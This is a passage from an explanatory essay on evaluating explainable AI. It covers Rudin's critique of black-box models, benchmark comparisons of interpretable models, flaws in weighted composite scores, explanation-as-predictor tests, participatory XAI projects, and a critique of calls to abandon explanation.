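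In a widely cited 2019 article, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejected the idea of a general trade-off, arguing that when the data consist of meaningful, named features, a carefully built readable model is often about as accurate as a black box (a model too complex for people to follow). One reason is that people can find and fix the faults in a model they can read. For example, someone who noticed that the bank's table penalised applicants with two missed payments too heavily could replace the two missed-payment rows with one, "missed a card or loan payment", worth 0.6. The table would then be shorter and match the model exactly.

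Rudin also objected to explaining black boxes after the fact. She argued that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, while any other explanation would be wrong for some inputs. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) retell one of her examples in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, in which a method gave almost the same explanation for labelling a photograph of a dog "husky" as for labelling it "flute".

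Recent evidence on accuracy mostly supports Rudin, at least for tabular data. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared models on 13 public datasets with between 270 and 8,192 rows. For the yes-or-no tasks, they reported AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Four kinds of black box averaged 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, and 0.883 for a plain linear model. If a bank got the same results on 1,000 pairs of borrowers, one who defaults and one who repays, the black box would give the defaulter the higher risk score in about 917 pairs and the additive model in about 900.

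A large lender might care about those 17 pairs. The gap could also be wider in practice, because 0.917 is an average over four kinds of black box and a bank would use only the best. Additive models aren't always easy to read either, since one of the datasets has 57 features and would need 57 curves. However, Rudin would recommend redesigning the additive models by hand, and nobody did that. The results also don't cover language models, for which no readable alternative performs comparably.

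### Keeping the criteria apart

The most cautious way to compare models on performance and explainability is to report every criterion separately. In 2020, Fauvel, Masson and Fromont proposed a profile that describes how well a model performs, whether people can read the model itself, whether the explanations cover single predictions or the whole model, what kind of information they contain, how faithful they are, and who can understand them. A bank could see from such a profile that a model was accurate but that only specialists could understand its explanations, though the bank would still have to decide how much that mattered.

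If the criteria are numbers, the bank can discard some models without making that judgement. It can drop a model if another scores higher on one criterion and no lower on the rest. Suppose model P scores 0.90 for performance and 0.40 for explainability, and model Q scores 0.80 and 0.50. Each scores higher on one criterion, so both stay. A third model with scores of 0.50 and 0.45 would be dropped, because Q scores higher on both.

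This rule needs no weights, and adding a bad model to the comparison can't remove a good one. But it often leaves several models, especially when there are many criteria. A model can remain by being slightly ahead on just one of them, and that lead may be measurement noise. The rule also assumes that an explainability score means the same thing for each model, which was not true of comprehensiveness for the two banks compared earlier.

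### Adding the criteria up

A weighted sum avoids being left with several models by turning the criteria into one total. Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *When Explainability Meets Privacy*, used one to study what happens to explanations when developers train a language model on text that software has rewritten to protect people's privacy. Their formula is:

composite score = α × F1 + (1 − α) × E

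E = ¼ × [ C₁ + (1 − S₁) + C₂ + (1 − S₂) ]

F1 measures how well a model classifies, and α is the weight on performance. C₁ and S₁ are comprehensiveness and sufficiency averaged over different numbers of removed words. C₂ and S₂ are "soft" versions, which hide part of each word's numerical representation instead of removing the word. The formula first rescales every measure so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It omits privacy because the researchers varied it separately.

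The best choice can depend on α. On film reviews, when performance had a weight of 0.25, models trained on the original text scored 0.516 and models trained on one kind of rewritten text scored 0.488. With a weight of 0.75, the models trained on the rewritten text scored higher, 0.693 to 0.669. These are averages over five models with standard deviations of about 0.2, so the differences may be noise, but they illustrate how changing the weights can change the ranking.

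Composite scores also don't show why one model beats another. Larger models had lower composite scores than smaller ones on all three datasets and at all three weights, but that alone doesn't show that larger models are harder to explain. Each score is a weighted sum of performance and explainability, so readers can recover both parts from the scores at two different weights. On film reviews, the larger models were about 0.14 lower on explainability and 0.34 lower on performance. They were also worse on both measures in the other two datasets. The larger models therefore did not trade one for the other, and their poor performance accounted for more of the gap than their explanations did.

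E has a similar problem, because it averages two metrics that test different claims. In the loan example, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is −0.3 for both the letter that names the change of address and the letter that names the missed card payment, so the average doesn't distinguish them.

A more serious weakness comes from the rescaling. Take P and Q again and give performance and explainability equal weight. Without rescaling, they tie at 0.65. After rescaling, the result depends on which other models are in the comparison:

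| Models compared | Total for P | Total for Q |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P, Q and a model with performance 0.50 and explainability 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| P, Q and a model with performance 0.85 and explainability 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In the second row, performance ranges from 0.50 to 0.90, so P's performance becomes 1 and Q's becomes 0.75. Explainability ranges only from 0.40 to 0.50, so P gets 0 and Q gets 1. Q's total is (0.75 + 1) / 2, or 0.875, and P's is 0.5. In the third row, explainability has a wider range than performance, and P has the higher total.

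Q beats the first added model on both criteria and P beats the second, so nobody should choose either. Yet which one is added determines whether P or Q wins, because it changes how much each criterion counts. Although the stated weights are equal in both cases, a gain of 0.1 in explainability is worth four times as much as the same gain in performance in the second row, but only a fifth as much in the third. A company that wanted to sell P could include a model with useless explanations in its comparison.

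Testers can prevent this by fixing the ends of each scale before they know which models they will compare. That is fairly easy for performance, where random guessing and a perfect score are natural limits. For some faithfulness metrics, they could use the rescaling that Edin and colleagues proposed. Somebody would still have to choose the weights. A bank that finds weighting too arbitrary could set a minimum accuracy and pick the model with the most faithful explanations among those that reach it.

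### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer found a way to avoid combining two unlike scales, by judging an explanation as if it were a model. If an explanation really describes how a model uses its features, they argue, people should be able to predict the model's outputs from it. They turn the explanation into a curve for each feature, read off the effect of each of a case's features, and add the effects up:

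g(x) = constant + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₚ(xₚ)

Here cⱼ is the curve for feature j. The score is the R² of g on new data, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that g reproduces. A perfect score is 1, and a negative score means g does worse than always guessing the average. Only the constant in g is fitted to the model's outputs, so fitting can't make up for a poor explanation.

One suitable explanation is a partial dependence plot. For each value of a feature, it shows what the model's average output would be if every case had that value and nothing else changed. In the loan example, the average score would be 0.85 if every applicant had missed a card payment and 0.55 if none had, so the effect is 0.3. The other two facts also have effects of 0.3. Adding these effects gives the same table of points as before, which is wrong by 0.15 for everyone and has an R² of 0.75. Selbæk and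 Hammer proved that when features are independent, no other sum of separate effects does better. The missing 0.25 comes from the interaction between the two missed payments.

The second bank adds 0.6 only if an applicant has missed both payments. It also scores 0.75 on this test if its applicants have the same mix of facts, so the two banks score the same, although they differed on comprehensiveness.

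Selbæk and Hammer tested four methods on their 13 datasets. As a check, they shuffled the values along each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong feature values:

| Method | R² with the real explanation | R² with shuffled values |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | −0.741 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 |

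Accumulated local effects are curves similar to partial dependence curves but built from small changes to real cases. SHAP and LIME explain one case at a time, so the researchers averaged each method's attributions within 20 ranges of each feature to get curves.

The ranking depends on the data. SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where features tend to be related, but lost on all five artificial datasets with independent features, by an average of only 0.005. The test can also distinguish between explanations where other metrics fail. Selbæk and Hammer report that the infidelity metric did not detect shuffled explanations, and that measures of complexity and sparseness rated damaged explanations above intact ones. Those two measures assess how simple an explanation is rather than whether it is true, so the last result counts less against them than it might seem to.

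In another, less reassuring check, Selbæk and Hammer skipped the explanation methods and made curves by averaging the model's outputs within ranges of each feature. With fitted weights for each curve, these curves scored 0.781, compared with 0.823 for SHAP and about 0.805 for partial dependence and accumulated local effects. Selbæk and Hammer write that the curves scored lower than every explanation method, but LIME scored only 0.762 with fitted weights. Anyone with a list of the model's outputs may therefore be able to get much of the score.

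When the same curves were used to predict the real outcome, the predictor built from SHAP had an AUC of 0.895, close to the 0.900 of the additive model fitted directly to the data. A bank that explains a black box through separate effects is therefore telling people about as much as a readable additive model would have told them. The black box's extra 0.017 comes from interactions, which strengthens Rudin's case because the bank would be gaining accuracy from the part of the model that its explanations leave out.

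The test is better suited to an overall account of a model than to a letter explaining a decision to one applicant, because averaging within ranges discards SHAP's detail about unusual cases. The test also covers only behaviour, so NIST's warning that explanations can match a model's predictions but still mislead people applies.

### Who decides, and at which step

All these methods require someone to choose a weight, a scale or a form of explanation. Several recent projects try to involve more people in these choices, each at a different stage of the work.

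In *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth* (2026), Islam, Islam and colleagues started with what people need. They surveyed 137 users of health apps in Bangladesh and spoke to four developers, six experts in explainable AI and ten doctors. Each user tried one of three apps that suggest possible causes for a person's symptoms.

The groups disagreed more sharply than those in most of the stakeholder surveys described earlier. Users wanted short reasons in plain language, while doctors wanted a ranked list of likely diagnoses linked to clinical guidelines. One expert said SHAP and LIME were for developers, not users, but the developers had hardly built any explanations into their apps. Experts saw an opportunity to help people who can't read, whereas one doctor wanted to restrict the apps to people with enough education. Users liked the idea of a doctor checking the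 app's advice, but doctors wanted to be paid for it, and one developer asked why they should use AI at all if they needed to invite professionals.

The researchers used this to propose a framework with five parts: human oversight, transparent logic, personalisation, local language and culture, and safeguards for trust and ethics. They would put human oversight in place first and add the others in roughly that order. They have not reported trying the framework in an app.

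The framework's final part is also meant to check that explanations are faithful to the system's true reasoning, but the framework doesn't specify how. Users wanted explanations that resemble a doctor's reasoning, such as "you reported these symptoms; therefore, these conditions are likely". If the model doesn't work that way, the explanation will be plausible but false.

Once developers know what people need, they have to write it down precisely enough to build and test. *From Quality Properties to Practice* offers a guideline with ten properties of a good requirement, which its researchers chose after surveying 20 practitioners. Its tool uses a language model to draft each requirement, check it against the guideline and help revise it. Of these projects, only this one has results from a trial. Six engineers wrote requirements 23.5% faster with the tool, and 18 software developers rated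 the results about as highly as requirements written by hand. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a difference in quality. The ratings also concerned how clear and practical the requirements were, which doesn't show whether the requirements matched what people need.

In spring 2025, 20 researchers met for four days at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, to design experiments that others could reuse. *Explainability in Focus*, the seminar report by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, describes first choosing what an explanation will be used for and then choosing the criteria for judging it. For an audit, the most important criteria include fidelity, stability and whether the auditor really understands the system, while the joint performance of people and AI isn't relevant. For improving a model, performance matters most. Whatever the use, the participants wanted to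 check that an explanation was correct before testing it on people.

They sketched three experiments but reported no results from any of them. The tasks were classifying tumours, auditing a hiring system for fairness, and choosing which patient gets a free bed in intensive care. In the intensive care experiment, nurses would choose a patient before and after seeing the AI's advice. The AI would be wrong 20% of the time, and the researchers would report those cases separately, which would show whether explanations lead people to accept bad advice. But no group would see false explanations, so the experiment couldn't show whether faithfulness makes a difference.

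Other researchers can interpret a metric's results only if they know what the metric assumes. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes that anyone who invents a metric should fill in a standard form. It has 12 fields, including the property the metric is meant to measure, its assumptions, its known failures, and how a method could score well without being any better. Another field records which metric should take priority when two conflict, and why. Gipiškis and Kurasova want workshops to adopt the cards first and conferences to follow.

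They provide one completed card, for the deletion curve. It clearly links the metric to a claim: deletion should take priority over insertion when users need to know which features the model can't do without. They also warn that related features can make the score "artificially low despite a good explanation". On a deletion curve, though, a smaller area is better, and related features would make the area larger. Perhaps "low" just means "bad" here, but the card has no field for which direction is better.

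The cards are also for people who introduce metrics, not for those who use them later with different settings. They would do little to help practitioners who assume that explanations are faithful or don't check whether they are.

| Project | Who decides | What they decide | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | Researchers, after consulting users, developers, experts and doctors | What explanations should provide | Survey and interviews only |
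| *From Quality Properties to Practice* | Requirements engineers, with a language model | How to word a requirement | Faster writing, no clear change in quality |
| Stumpf and colleagues | Researchers, according to the use | Which criteria to test, and how | Three designs, no results |
| Gipiškis and Kurasova | The inventor of a metric | What the metric assumes and when to use it | One completed card |

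### The case for abandoning explainable AI

Afroogh and colleagues think such reforms are a mistake because the whole approach is unsound. Their paper's 49 authors include Stefan Haufe, who had earlier called for explainable AI to define its problems formally. They compare reform to improving the walls and stairs of a house with faulty foundations. If experts approved an unfaithful explanation, they say, it would only be misinformation with an expert's endorsement. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) similarly argues that post-hoc explanation rests on a flawed premise, because a separate procedure with no formal connection to the model produces the explanation. That claim is too strong for Shapley values, which are calculated from the model's own outputs.

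Afroogh and colleagues base much of their argument on two supposed paradoxes. The first is that an explanation faithful to a complex model is too complicated for most people, while one they can understand is incomplete or false. This is a real difficulty, but they treat incomplete explanations as if they were false. For example, "Your score would have been 0.3 lower without the change of address" is short, easy to understand and true of the bank's model, although it doesn't mention missed payments.

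The second paradox develops Rudin's point. Suppose a simple model stands in for a black box to explain it. If the simple model is complete and faithful, the black box was understandable all along and needed no special explanation. If it isn't, people need a third model to explain how the first two are related, then a fourth, and so on forever. The paper compares this regress to Russell's paradox, a contradiction in set theory.

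It isn't a contradiction. If a complete explanation makes the black box unnecessary, the bank can use the simple model instead, which is a success. People who use an incomplete explanation need to know how large the gap is, but they don't need another model to explain it. Selbæk and Hammer measured this without a third model, and found that their curves for SHAP reproduce about 80% of the variation in the models being explained. The argument also doesn't apply to explanations that involve no substitute model, such as a counterfactual tested on the black box itself.

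The practical evidence is stronger, though not all of it supports the conclusion. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians whose diagnostic accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased AI with explanations. The explanations evidently didn't prevent the drop, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether they contributed to it, since biased advice would probably have misled people anyway.

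Afroogh and colleagues cite another study, in which a model read requests for brain scans and chose how to carry them out. Deleting the words that its explanations highlighted made it much less accurate, but experts said the highlights often missed the clinically decisive terms. Afroogh and colleagues say that the highlights frequently misrepresented the model's reasoning, but it is equally plausible that the highlights were faithful and the model relied on the wrong words. They later admit that nobody can tell whether the model, the explanation or the deletion test was at fault. This uncertainty is a better reason to improve tests of faithfulness than to give up on explanations.

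They want experts in each field to test AI systems and certify those that perform reliably, instead of giving users explanations. Doctors used paracetamol safely for decades without fully understanding how it works, because trials had shown that it worked. Certification would suit many medical uses, where people can eventually find out whether a diagnosis was right. It suits credit less well, because a bank can't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and a model can predict repayment accurately while discriminating by race. The law also requires the bank to tell an applicant why it refused her, which certification wouldn't do.

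The new approach would still require measuring faithfulness. Afroogh and colleagues would keep the analysis of models' internals, which they call "model-centered interpretability", so that developers can find faults and make systems safer. They want this analysis to be faithful, so developers would face the same conflicts between metrics even if users never saw an explanation.

### Settling a specification or recording a disagreement

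The collaborative projects have so far recorded more disagreements than they have settled. Gipiškis and Kurasova say their cards don't resolve disputes over which properties an explanation should have. Participants at Dagstuhl defined fidelity as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's decision-making. But one of them, Peter Clark, had described explanations in his talk as arguments for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect what the model did. The Dagstuhl report includes both views. It also recommends considering comprehensiveness and sufficiency but doesn't choose between them, so two teams could follow it and still rank the bank's letters in opposite orders.

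Some disagreements can be resolved without choosing one side. A health app can give users a short reason and doctors a ranked list, and developers can test each against the same model. Bringing people together helps in these cases because it shows that they are asking different questions, which researchers can then specify separately.

Other disagreements allow only one outcome. An app either admits people with little education or excludes them. If a refusal letter has room for one reason, the bank has to choose one comparison group. More discussion may not bring the bank and its applicants closer to agreement, because their interests differ. Someone with authority over both, such as a regulator, would have to hear them and decide, but none of the four projects gives anyone that authority.

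A simple way to check whether a group has really agreed on a specification is to have two testers who weren't at the meetings use its document to score the same explanation of the same model, and see whether their scores match. None of the four projects has reported doing this.
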